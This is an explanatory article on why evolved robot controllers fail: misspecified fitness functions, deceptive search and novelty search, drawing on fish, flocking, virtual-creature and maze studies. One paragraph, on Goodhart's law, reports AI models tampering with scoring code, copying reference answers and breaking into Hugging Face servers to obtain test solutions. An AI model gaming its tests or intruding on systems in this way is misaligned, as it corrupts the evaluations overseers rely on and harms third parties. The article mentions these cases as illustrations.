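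A larger population helps by making more attempts. At the 10% rate, an algorithm that produces 100 new strings per generation would need about 170 generations on average to produce the right one, and one that produces 1,000 would need about 17. A larger population is also more likely to contain a controller that began on the far side of the dip, but that controller still has to survive long enough to improve. An early version of the fish-like controller might score only 0.70, and a population full of tight followers would crowd it out before it reached 0.849.

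For the zebrafish robot, these odds depend on how many weights have to change together, which nobody knows. If only a few must change, occasional large mutations might get the search past the easy behaviour. If hundreds must change in a coordinated way, random jumps have almost no chance of working, and the search needs a way to preserve the intermediate controllers.

### What makes a behaviour easy?

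An easy behaviour needs few of the robot's inputs. A robot can stay with the group by turning towards the other fish, and it needs only the directions of the four fish to do so. To behave like a fish, it must also take account of the wall, the others' headings and its own speed. Suppose a much simpler network connects each input directly to the turning output, and following requires only that four weights have the right sign. A random network would then have a one in 16 chance of following, and a first population of 60 would contain about four followers. If a behaviour needed the right sign on all 18 weights, the chance would be one in 262,144. The actual network has a hidden layer, and the sizes of its weights also matter, but a behaviour with more requirements is still less likely to arise by chance.

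These odds mean that many weight settings produce an easy behaviour. Doncieux points out that any number of different networks can give the same behaviour. In the zebrafish network, for example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections would leave the robot's swimming unchanged. Such swaps are possible for every behaviour, so they alone give following no advantage. Following is easier because it tolerates more variation in the weights, so both the first random networks and later mutations are more likely to produce it.

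Early rewards also matter, and the way the fish score is calculated probably favoured the follower. A group of five has ten pairs, and the robot is in four of them, so it contributes 40% of the distances between individuals but 20% of the speeds. If the other four matched the reference exactly, a robot whose distances to them were never fish-like would score about 0.53 for spacing, while one whose speed was never fish-like would score about 0.68 for speed. Fully correcting the spacing would raise the total score by about 14%, compared with 8% for fully correcting the speed.

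Once a population has found such a behaviour, it can lose its alternatives quickly. If selection keeps the better half and every survivor leaves two offspring, the descendants of a single controller can fill a population of 60 in six generations. The review *Evolutionary robotics* attributes the field's limited progress towards complex robots to this convergence on one family of designs and to the short-term nature of selection. Added complexity often improves a controller's score only after many generations, but selection acts on the current score.

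In *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014) studied this problem in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. They made three versions of the task, which required the robots to communicate, remember or learn. Each ability needs some neural structure that doesn't help the robot until it is complete. Selecting robots by task score often led to simple behaviours that didn't use the ability, but rewarding new behaviour often produced it. The networks were therefore capable of the harder behaviours, and the search stopped at the easy ones because of how it rewarded intermediate steps.

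### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The related term in AI safety is reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers now apply the term to systems that tamper with the test itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models had altered scoring code or copied stored reference answers during programming and research tasks. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face to retrieve the solution to a test. These are cases of misspecification, since the system scores well without producing the behaviour the designer wanted. The fish follower fits this everyday sense poorly, because it scored less than it could have. It may fit a formal definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed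 in 2022, under which a proxy is safe from hacking only if raising it can never lower the true objective. If the looser follower in the example swims more like a fish than the tight one, returning to tight following raises the score but makes the robot less fish-like, even though the fish-like controller has the highest score of all.

### Goal refiners and process helpers

In *Beyond black-box optimization* (2014), Doncieux and Mouret reviewed the ways roboticists had altered selection and sorted them by which role of the fitness function they change. A goal refiner adds a requirement, which changes which controllers count as best. A process helper makes the search more efficient and is not meant to change which controllers count as best. Either kind is task-specific if it uses knowledge of how to solve the task, and task-agnostic if it doesn't.

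Misspecification calls for a goal refiner. When their robots swam in loops, Cazenille and colleagues refined the goal by adding polarisation to the score, which drew on knowledge of that task. Simulator noise is a goal refiner that doesn't depend on the task. Roboticists add it so that controllers will work on a physical robot, but it also lowers the score of any controller that performs superbly under exact conditions and badly under slightly different ones. *Evolutionary robotics* warns that methods for crossing the reality gap often change the goal covertly in this way.

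Deception calls for a process helper. The diversity objectives in the NSGA-III runs are an example, because the team still picked its final controller by biomimetism. In the invented example, such an objective might keep the looser follower long enough for its descendants to become fish-like. Process helpers can also address the bootstrap problem. In *Overcoming the bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics using behavioral diversity*, Mouret and Doncieux had the search explore different behaviours until some controller scored above the minimum, when selection on the task could begin.

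The wrong kind of remedy can waste effort or make matters worse. A process helper applied to the dancing robot would produce robots that dance better. A goal refiner may get a search past a dip, but it also changes what is rewarded. In the fish example, selection would accept the step from tight to looser following only if speed counted more than three times as much as spacing. Selection would then favour fish that swim at the right speed, almost wherever their companions are.

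The distinction is less clear in practice because a method meant as a helper can accidentally change the goal. Doncieux and Mouret classify such methods as helpers unless the change is obvious. Lehman and Stanley caution that helpers that encourage diversity can still fail if local optima are everywhere, or if differences in the weights are a poor guide to differences in behaviour. Cazenille and colleagues add that rewarding diversity may make the algorithm explore when it should be improving the solutions it has, which can prevent it from reaching some of the desired behaviours.

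A goal refiner is also hard to judge while the search is stuck. When a new term seems too weak to change the robot's behaviour, the search may never have reached the controllers that the term favours.

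## Where else have evolved controllers met the score and missed the point?

Twenty-two years before Cazenille and colleagues evolved their group-following robot, Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried and failed to evolve simulated fish that swim in a school. They reported the result in their 1996 paper, *(Not) Evolving Collective Behaviours in Synthetic Fish*.

### Schools of simulated fish

Each fish had a small neural network as its controller and moved in three dimensions with realistic inertia and drag. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten rewarded the fish for behaviours such as matching their neighbours' speed or keeping a certain distance from them. *Evolving flocking in embodied agents* (Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019) reports that the only group behaviours that evolved were clumping together and scattering.

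Zaera, Cliff and Bruten blamed the difficulty of writing a score. They knew of no research on real or artificial animals that used "a quantitative scalar measure of schooling". Ward, Gobet and Kendall quote this remark in *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology* (2001). The failed scores drew on three rules that Craig Reynolds published in 1987 for animating flocks: move towards the centre of your neighbours, don't collide with them, and match their direction. Ward and colleagues reasoned that since these rules had not worked as a fitness function, the rules must leave out part of what schooling is.

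That conclusion is too quick, because a search can fail even when the score is right. Ramos and colleagues point out that Zaera, Cliff and Bruten published neither the fitness functions they tried nor detailed measurements of what evolved, so nobody can now score a good school by the same rules and compare it with their results. Other features of the experiment may also have contributed to the failure. *Evolving Flocking Navigation Controllers for Adaptive Swarms* (Felt and Koonce, 2012), a student project at Swarthmore College, notes that the fish networks had only five hidden units, that their weights had to lie between 0 and 1, and that evolution stopped after 100 generations.

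Felt and Koonce removed these obstacles and still failed. Their agents moved in a plane with almost no physics and knew exactly where their nearest neighbours were. The weights had no limits, and most experiments ran for 1,000 generations of 300 controllers. The first score gave an agent points for being a suitable distance from the others and almost none for being too close, but the groups collapsed into a clump. With an added penalty for crowding, the agents formed a well-spaced cluster that moved slowly in one direction, much like a flock. In longer simulations, however, they kept drifting apart, possibly because the original tests were short enough to end before a slowly expanding cluster became too widely spaced.

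### One flock or several

Ramos and colleagues also began with Reynolds' three rules, but they published their formulas. Their simulated robots were discs 10 centimetres across that could sense one another up to 25 centimetres away. The first score, which they called local, was

F = Σ (C + S + A) / T + M

where the sum runs over the T time steps of a test. The terms for Reynolds' rules are

- cohesion, C = (1/N) Σ (1 − dᵢ/R), where N is the number of robots, dᵢ the distance to the i-th neighbour and R the sensor range
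- separation, S = −(1/N) Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if robot i has collided and 0 otherwise
- alignment, A = (1/N) Σ ψₖ, where ψₖ is the polarisation of robot k and the neighbours within its range

Ramos and colleagues added the last term, M, after their first robots flocked without leaving their starting place. M is the average distance the robots have moved, divided by 5 metres and capped at 1.

Ramos and colleagues ran the search 30 times, each for 6,000 generations of 100 controllers. Every controller steered swarms of 5, 8, 11 and 16 robots for 300 simulated seconds at a time. They then tested the best controller 400 more times. It produced neat flocks, but in almost half the tests the swarm split into two. They tried reducing the weight of cohesion or alignment to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the swarm broke up every time.

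The second score, which they called global, keeps S and M and replaces the other two terms:

Fᵍ = Σ (Cᵍ + S + Aᵍ) / T + M

Cᵍ is 1 divided by the number of separate groups, and Aᵍ is the polarisation of the whole swarm. Two robots are in the same group if they are within 25 centimetres of each other or if a chain of such neighbours connects them. In a third set of runs, Ramos and colleagues dropped the alignment term as well. The averages for the best controller from each set of 30 runs were:

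| Fitness function | Polarisation | Number of groups | Share of robots in the main group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| Global | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Global, no alignment term | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

The local score was misspecified because none of its terms measured whether the swarm was in one piece, which is also why changing the weights did not help. Suppose eight robots split into two flocks of four, which head in opposite directions without collisions. Every robot is aligned with all the neighbours it can sense, so A is 1. Cohesion depends on the spacing within each flock, and both flocks travel more than 5 metres, so M is 1 too. The split therefore barely lowers the local score. Under the global score, Aᵍ is 0 and Cᵍ is 0.5, which gives a total of 1.5 instead of the 3 that a single flock would earn.

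The comparison between the first two rows of the table is partly circular, because the global score rewards polarisation and the number of groups, so controllers selected by that score ought to do well on both. The third row is better evidence, because the robots were almost as well aligned as before even though nothing in the score rewarded alignment. Ramos and colleagues explain that a group can travel together most easily if its members turn together, because a robot that turns at a different moment loses contact with the others. Rewarding an outcome can therefore make it unnecessary to reward one of its ingredients separately.

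The global score also produced a manoeuvre that nobody had asked for. The robots started at random positions, some out of range of their nearest neighbour. For about the first 30 seconds they drove in small circles until they had found one another, then set off. The loops were useful here, although Cazenille and colleagues had tried to remove loops from their robot's path.

These results weaken the argument that Ward and colleagues based on the 1996 failure. Two of Reynolds' rules and a reward for moving were enough to evolve a flock when the score measured the whole group. The results do not show why the 1996 attempt failed, because the robots in the later study moved in two dimensions, had no inertia and evolved for 60 times as many generations. Trianni and López-Ibáñez also evolved flocking, using separate objectives instead of a single total score.

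### Bodies that fall instead of walking

Many of the field's best-known failures circulated for years only as conference stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them from the people involved. One concerns Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved both the bodies and the controllers of virtual creatures made of connected blocks.

Sims wanted creatures that crawled, walked or otherwise moved across the ground, and he scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that toppled over, and some somersaulted on the way down to travel further. The video on Sims's page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes outtakes of such "unexpected methods of cheating".

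Lehman and colleagues classify this case as a misspecified fitness function, but whether that is right depends on how tall a creature can grow. When a column topples, its centre moves sideways by about half the column's height. Over ten seconds, a column 2 metres tall would therefore average 0.1 metres per second, and a decent walker would beat it. A column 20 metres tall would average 1 metre per second. If creatures can easily grow tall, a falling tower may get the highest score, and a better search would only find a taller one. If height is limited, the tower is a local optimum that is easy to reach because it needs no coordination between the joints.

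Sims's remedy works in either case. He switched off friction and the creature's muscles, then let the body settle before he started measuring. The team that evolved modular robots in Nelson and colleagues' survey also let the body settle first. In another experiment, two creatures competed for a cube between them, and Sims made taller creatures start further away so that they could not win by falling on it. Designers still include posture in the score. *ECo-MoE* (2026), which evolves robot bodies made of small cubes, includes a task where the reward also depends on how much of the body drops below a set height.

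Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, wanted to evolve creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped 7 centimetres, but occasionally a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, and some scores rose almost tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

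Both of Krcah's scores were misspecified, since a tall enough body could outscore any real jumper. Sims had also evolved jumpers, using a measure that differed from Krcah's second score only in taking the height of whichever part of the creature was lowest. The falling pole would have scored low on this measure, because its head comes down as its foot goes up.

### Errors in the simulated physics

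Sims's jumpers also scored by exploiting an error in the program that handled collisions, which threw a creature into the air if two corners of its body touched in a certain way. The simulator's first method of calculating motion was accurate at ordinary speeds but built up errors in fast movements, so his swimmers gained energy from nowhere by twitching small body parts very quickly.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had similar trouble with soft robots made of many cells. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The robots that evolved had only a few cells. In one step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the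 ground and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

A good walker might well have scored lower than the vibrating robot in the unrepaired simulator, so the comparison from the previous section would point to misspecification. But rewriting the formula would not have helped, because a physical robot that covered the ground that fast would have been a success. The fault lay in the simulated physics used to calculate the score, which makes this an extreme case of the reality gap. Researchers now take precautions. For *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study with the small wheeled robot e-puck, the researchers rebuilt the robot in a new simulator and verified each component before they used it. They also scored only the time robots spent at the food, because they wanted to see whether signals would emerge by themselves, and a bonus for signalling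 would have made the signal part of the goal.

### Eating every second item

A controller can exploit a regular pattern in the test just as it can exploit an error in the physics. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetime which foods are nutritious and which are poisonous. The network saw one item at a time and decided whether to eat it. Its score rose with each nutritious item eaten and fell with each poisonous one. They randomly reassigned which foods were nutritious so that evolution could not build the answer into the weights.

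Lehman and colleagues report that some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, including the ones that identified the food. This puzzled the team, since a network can't learn about foods that it can't tell apart. But the items always alternated between food and poison, so a network could get nearly everything right by eating every other one. The score was misspecified for these tests, because a network that learns has to try each food to find out whether it is poisonous, and so makes more mistakes than one that alternates. The team solved the problem by presenting the items in random order.

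Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the repaired design in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*. Each simulated day contains two nutritious and two poisonous items in random order. A weak pattern remains, because after a nutritious item only one of the other three items that day is nutritious. The next item is therefore of the opposite kind two times out of three within a day, and half the time from one day to the next. A network that always guessed the opposite kind would be right about 63% of the time at most, even if it knew what the last item had been. The best networks from the two main versions of the published experiment had median scores of 78% and 94%, so this strategy cannot explain their results.

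Randomising the food corrected the goal, but the same project still ran into local optima. In preliminary runs, Ellefsen and colleagues could not reliably evolve working networks unless they also rewarded networks for making different choices from the rest of the population.

### Spinning robots, good and bad

Evolved robots often turn in circles, and the behaviour is not always a fault. The European Swarm-bots project wanted groups of small robots to gather in one place, and its first score rewarded them for staying close to the centre of the group. On the project page *Evolving clustering formation*, the team reports that the robots, once gathered, often turned on the spot, which it identified as a local optimum. Presumably a small cluster that stays where it is never meets the other clusters. The team added a second term that rewarded driving straight. This treats a search problem by changing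 the goal, since a robot that has joined the group now scores higher if it keeps moving.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors to reach a lamp. A well-known hand design connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the evolved robots instead reached the lamp by spinning in a series of loops, which they tightened or widened according to the light. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large share of the possible weight settings produced spinning, while the hand design required delicately balanced weights that made up only a tiny share.

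This directly supports the idea that the search favours behaviours that many settings can produce. Here the easy behaviour was also a good one. The spinning robots still worked at high speeds, where the hand design could not correct its course quickly enough. They also coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. The designers had a particular movement in mind, but their goal was a robot that reached the lamp, and the spinning robots did that.

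Moriarty and Miikkulainen had a similar experience in 1996 with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor was not working. The arm instead turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that the momentum swung the whole arm round. The evolved controller did what the designers wanted, so the fault was visible only in the slow progress of the search and not in the score.

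### Two cases from 2026

*On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a mild case of the bootstrap problem. The robots had to fetch objects from a source and bring them to a nest, and the score gave no credit for getting closer to the source. Controllers for the whole task took 30 generations to score consistently above zero, though they did eventually evolve. Specialists, which did only part of the job and started close to the objects, could score early on just by driving in circles. This didn't solve the task, but it produced scores that selection could act on.

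*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) reports a failure that fits none of the three diagnoses. Its simulated agents have neural networks that change as they age. Some controllers learned their task only at the two end points of development. When the researchers tested them at other ages, they no longer behaved as they had learned to, and some kept rotating. The search had worked and the score measured the right thing, but the tests during evolution covered too few conditions. Felt and Koonce's drifting flock may have the same problem, with time instead of age.

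### Stories chosen for surprise

The anecdotes in the collection can't show how often evolved controllers go wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and picked the ones they call the "greatest hits". Nobody knows how many uneventful experiments were run for each one. Lehman and colleagues write that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often through a gap between what they meant to select and what they actually selected. This judgement is based on experience, but it covers only surprises, and most failures may not be surprising.

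The selection also affects which kinds of failure appear. Lehman and colleagues sort the stories into four groups, covering misspecified fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, solutions better than anyone expected, and resemblances to living things. None of the groups is for searches that got stuck. A robot that follows its companions a little too closely and never improves makes a worse story than a creature that somersaults. The collection would therefore look much the same whether deception was rare or the usual reason for failure. It also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed.

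The stories do establish that these failures happen, in very different systems and to experienced people. One well-documented case is enough to show that they happen, and the accounts come from the researchers themselves, though they can be hard to check. The main text of the 2015 paper by Ellefsen and colleagues describes the random order of the food but doesn't mention that an earlier design, which alternated the food, had failed. Published papers leave out many failures, as Nelson and colleagues cautioned, and the collection leaves out nearly everything except failures, so averaging the two would not give a failure rate.

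Ramos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi evolved four simulated Khepera robots to stay close together and move towards a light. They ran the search ten times with the same fitness function and got a variety of strategies, including flocking in one run.

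## Does rewarding different behaviour free the search?

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) note in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* that each of the ten runs by Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi converged on only one strategy. A run that converges early on an easy behaviour has little chance of finding anything else. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding controllers for being different from one another, which requires deciding what kind of difference to reward.

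### Different weights, same behaviour

Older techniques reward differences in the genes, which for a robot controller are usually the weights of its neural network. Fitness sharing, for example, makes similar controllers compete mainly with one another, so dissimilar ones are more likely to survive.

A neural network's weights are a poor guide to its behaviour. The zebrafish network's 100 interchangeable hidden units can be put in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders without changing how the robot swims, so each way of swimming corresponds to an enormous number of sets of weights, many of them very different from each other. A population of 60 reordered copies would score highly for genetic diversity even though all 60 robots swam identically. Conversely, a tiny change to one weight can determine whether a robot turns left or right at a wall, and so where it ends up.

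Comparing behaviour directly avoids both errors. It also removes the need to define a distance between networks with different structures, as Mouret and Doncieux's 2012 study, *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, notes. The designer instead needs a behaviour characterisation, a list of numbers that sums up what the robot did during a test.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, removed the task score from selection altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, works like this:

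1. Test each controller and record its behaviour characterisation. In a maze, this can be just the two coordinates of the place where the robot ends up.
2. Measure the distance from this behaviour to the behaviours of the current population and to those in an archive, which holds earlier behaviours that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest of these behaviours. The result is the controller's novelty.
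4. Breed from the controllers with the highest novelty, and add a behaviour to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Check separately whether any controller has completed the task, because novelty doesn't measure that.

As a formula, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i from 1 to k

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour and dist is whatever measure of difference the designer has chosen.

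Suppose k is 2 and the archive contains three end positions in a maze, A at (0, 0), B at (3, 4) and C at (6, 8). We ignore the rest of the population to keep the sums short. A new robot stops at (3, 0), which is 3 units from A, 4 from B and about 8.5 from C. Its novelty is the average of the two smallest distances, 3.5. Another robot stops at (9, 12), which is 5 units from C and 10 from B, so its novelty is 7.5. The second robot is more likely to have offspring, even if the first stopped next to the goal.

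The reward for stopping at (9, 12) falls once that point is in the archive. The next robot to stop there is 0 units from its nearest neighbour and 5 from the second nearest, so its novelty is only 2.5. A search that rewards closeness to the goal would give the same score to every robot that stopped at this dead end.

Lehman and Stanley argue that rewarding new behaviour pushes the search from simple behaviours towards harder ones. At first, a two-legged robot can do something new by falling over in a different way. Once the search has found the easy ways of falling, a robot can only do something new by staying upright a little longer, and eventually by taking steps. There are too many possible networks to try them all, but there are far fewer behaviours, because a robot's body and surroundings limit what it can do.

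### Keeping the task score beside diversity

A less radical method keeps the task score and adds behavioural diversity as a second objective. The algorithm records each controller's task score and behaviour, and calculates its average behavioural distance from the rest of the population. It then selects for both task score and distance using Pareto dominance, as in the NSGA-III runs with the zebrafish robot. At the end, the designer picks the controller with the best task score.

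In the invented example, the tight follower had a slightly higher task score than the looser one. Suppose tight followers fill most of the population, and each has an average behavioural distance of 0.05 from the other robots, while the looser follower's is 0.12. Neither type dominates the other, so the looser follower can survive. If its descendants multiply, their average distance drops, and they need a better task score to survive.

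Adding an objective that rewards unusual behaviour can't remove the best controller from the Pareto front, because no other controller can dominate the one with the highest task score. The method is therefore a process helper, meaning that it aids the search without changing which controller counts as best. Its drawback is that the most unusual controller in the population is also on the front, however useless it is, and takes a place that a better one could have used.

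A diversity objective of this kind compares a controller only with others in the current population, so the search may return to behaviours that died out earlier. Novelty search uses its archive to discourage this. Some researchers combine the two by using novelty, measured with an archive, as the second objective.

### Two mazes with tempting dead ends

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a maze within 400 time steps. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four indicated roughly which way the goal lay. An evolved neural network used only these ten readings to set two outputs, which controlled turning and forward or backward movement.

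The fitness function was

f = 300 − d

where d is the straight-line distance between the robot and the goal at the end of the test. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, which made them local optima. In the medium maze, the robot had to weave through a difficult passage to beat the score of a dead end. The hard maze was more deceptive, because the search had to pass through controllers that ended much further from the goal.

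Lehman and Stanley used the evolutionary algorithm NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections. They kept the same settings throughout, with a population of 250 and at most 250,000 tests per run, and changed only the reward. One set of runs rewarded fitness, another rewarded novelty with k = 15, and a third gave every controller a random score. Each set had 40 runs per maze.

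| Reward | Medium maze solved | Average tests needed | Hard maze solved | Average tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. The same algorithm solved the maze almost every time when it rewarded novelty, so the algorithm and its networks were capable of the task. The results are also good evidence against relying on genetic diversity. The fitness runs still ended up in the dead ends, even though NEAT divided their populations into species of similar networks and protected new structures from immediate competition.

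Novelty search also solved the medium maze with simpler networks, which averaged about 25 connections compared with 67 for fitness-based search. Lehman and Stanley suggest that fitness-based search often misses compact solutions because they are hidden behind deceptive parts of the fitness landscape.

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 paper reuses these figures, so it isn't a replication. It adds evidence from a simulated two-legged robot, whose controllers walked significantly further when evolved for novelty than when evolved for the objective. The paper gives the number of fitness runs that solved the hard maze as three in one place and four in another, but the difference hardly matters because 39 novelty runs solved it.

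A more serious limitation is that Lehman and Stanley built the mazes to be deceptive. The experiment shows how badly a reasonable-looking score can mislead a search, but not how often this happens in ordinary robot tasks. The score was also arguably a poor choice, since anyone who had seen the maze could have rewarded progress along the right corridor. Woolley and Stanley reply that the maze represents problems where nobody knows the intermediate steps beforehand. This reply is fair for a task such as swimming like a fish, but less so when the designer can work out some of the steps.

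### Robots that share a charger

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen tried novelty search on swarms. They used NEAT with a population of 200, ran each method 30 times and tested every controller in ten simulations with different starting positions.

In the first task, seven simulated robots had to gather in one place in a square arena three metres across, but they could sense one another only within 25 centimetres. The fitness function rewarded a short average distance from the robots to the centre of the group at the end of the test. Novelty search characterised behaviour by this average distance, the number of separate clusters, or both, measured every five seconds.

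The fitness function was not deceptive here, and the fitness runs nearly always found a good solution. Novelty search with the combined characterisation did about as well, and was ahead from about generation 5 to generation 40. Gomes and colleagues traced this early lead to an easy behaviour at the start. Randomly placed robots are already fairly close together, so they get a moderate score if they stand still or wander about. About 40% of the controllers in the fitness runs fell into the two groups of behaviour with no real gathering, compared with 10% in the novelty runs that used distance to the centre.

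Those novelty runs also found strategies that the fitness runs missed. In one, the robots drove to the walls, followed them and then curved back through the middle, where they formed a loose cluster. A robot that only drives to the walls and follows them ends up far from the others and gets a low score, so selection on fitness tends to discard this behaviour before the return to the middle can evolve.

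The other task was harder. Five robots shared one charging station that could hold only one of them at a time. A full battery held 1,000 units of energy. A robot used 5 units per second standing still and 10 at full speed, and each test lasted 250 seconds. The score was

F = 0.9 × (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 × (average energy)

with energy expressed as a fraction of a full battery. The highest score in practice was about 0.98.

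Of the 30 fitness runs, ten came close to this maximum, and ten never produced a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. Gomes and colleagues found two behaviours in the unsuccessful runs. In one, the first robot to find the station stayed there until the end while the other four ran out of energy. In the other, all five robots hardly moved.

The second behaviour can look like progress under the formula. Five robots that drive at full speed and never charge run out of energy after 100 seconds. Their energy averages 20% of a full battery over the whole test, which earns 0.02. If they stand still, they last 200 seconds, average 40% and earn 0.04. This doubles their score, but they have no chance of finding the charger and still run out of energy 50 seconds before the end. The search had few better controllers to build on at first, since only about 1% of random controllers kept a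 robot alive to the end in any of their ten tests.

Novelty search using a simple characterisation, the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots, did significantly better than fitness-based search. It consistently produced controllers that kept four or five robots alive. In some of the successful swarms, a robot left the charging station when another approached. In others, a robot charged, moved a short distance away and waited almost motionless until it needed energy again.

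### Results across tasks and distances

The maze and charger studies cover only a few tasks, and each compared behaviours differently. Mouret and Doncieux therefore tested the main published methods of encouraging behavioural diversity in a common framework, using three tasks and two ways of encoding the networks. Behavioural diversity substantially improved the search regardless of the task or encoding. The multi-objective methods were the most efficient, which supports selecting for both the task score and diversity.

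They also compared task-specific distances with a general one, the Hamming distance, which needs no knowledge of the task. It counts the positions at which two strings of digits differ. The computer converts two robots' sensor and motor readings to zeros and ones, then compares the records. If one record is 10110 and the other is 10011, the distance is two. The Hamming distance was at least as efficient as the task-specific distances.

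That result is encouraging for anyone who doesn't know which features of a behaviour matter, but *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* reports that the benefit of diversity depends on the measure chosen. The paper proposes using several measures. The algorithm can average them, which requires calculating all of them in every generation, or switch between them at random, which takes less computation. This may spare the designer from having to choose just one measure, but someone still has to come up with the candidates.

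### The designer's proxy returns

Novelty search removes the task score from selection, but the designer still chooses how to characterise behaviour. The robot's end position worked well in the maze because the task was to reach a position. If Lehman and Stanley had characterised behaviour by average speed, novelty search would have favoured robots that moved at unusual speeds, whether or not they left a dead end.

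In the charging task, the simple characterisation consisted of nearly the same two quantities as the fitness function. A search that rewards each new number of survivors will eventually reward having five survivors. Novelty search did not use the fitness score in this experiment, but it still relied on the designers' knowledge of the task.

Gomes and colleagues reply that a characterisation needs less knowledge than a detailed fitness function. The designer has to know which features matter, but not how they combine to produce a good solution or in what order they should evolve. In the charging task, nobody had to decide whether survival should count nine times as much as energy. Lehman and Stanley claim only that novelty search may find solutions that a search for an objective can't, not that it is easier to set up.

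A characterisation can also merge behaviours that the search needs to keep apart, a problem called conflation. Gomes and colleagues cite Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) on how conflation can prevent new solutions from evolving. Lehman and Stanley measured the effect in the hard maze by characterising each robot only by its fitness, so that all robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical. A robot on the correct path could then be treated as familiar because of another in a dead end, even if the two were on opposite sides of the maze. This version solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, more than fitness-based search but far fewer than the original version's 39.

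Losing detail did much less harm when the characterisation merged only neighbouring positions. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into grids and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two to an extremely fine one, with 40 runs each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 tests. Runs with the worst grid, which had 16 squares, needed about 117,000 tests on average, roughly three times as many as with the original version.

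The two experiments suggest that the amount of information in a characterisation matters less than which behaviours it merges. Treating two neighbouring spots as one did little harm, because a robot that reached a distant part of the maze still counted as new. Merging behaviours can even help. In the charging task, the simple characterisation ignored speed, which kept the search from collecting robots that differed only in how fast they drove. But the strategy of charging and then waiting motionless evolved less often with this characterisation than with one that included speed.

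### Too many ways to be different

If a robot can behave differently in countless useless ways, a search for novelty may spend its time on those. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, so that the robot could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could count as novel by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze.

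If a maze of 10 by 10 squares sits inside an open field of 100 by 100, it contains only 100 of the 10,000 places where a robot could stop, so 99% of the possible novelty is outside the maze. The outside is also easier to explore because nothing blocks the robot. Fitness-based search still did no better than novelty search in the open maze. It solved the maze in only 2 of 100 runs, which is not significantly worse than novelty search.

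Long characterisations did not cause the same trouble in the maze and gathering tasks, even though every added number multiplies the possible behaviours. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per test, giving 400 numbers, and found no significant loss of performance in the enclosed maze. Gomes and colleagues used up to 100 numbers in the gathering task without trouble. They explain that the numbers are closely related because a robot cannot jump across the arena between measurements, so most combinations are physically impossible.

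Adding just two features to the simple characterisation did more harm in the charging task. When Gomes and colleagues added average speed and average distance from the charger, novelty search did significantly worse. Robots can easily vary both without surviving, so the search explored many combinations of the two, nearly all with one survivor or none. The harm came from adding features that were easy to vary and had little to do with the task, not from the number of features.

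Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for tasks with a deceptive score, an intuitive way to characterise behaviour, and physical limits on what the robot can do. The designer has to guess whether the score is deceptive before running the search. Novelty search may also improve the population's capacity to produce new behaviour, known as evolvability. If a controller's offspring tend to behave in new ways, more of them will be selected, so controllers with such offspring should become common. Doncieux, Laflaquière and colleagues state this claim strongly in the title of their paper, *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*. Greater evolvability gives the search more behaviours to choose from, but they may still have nothing to do with the task.

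### When diversity pulls against fitness

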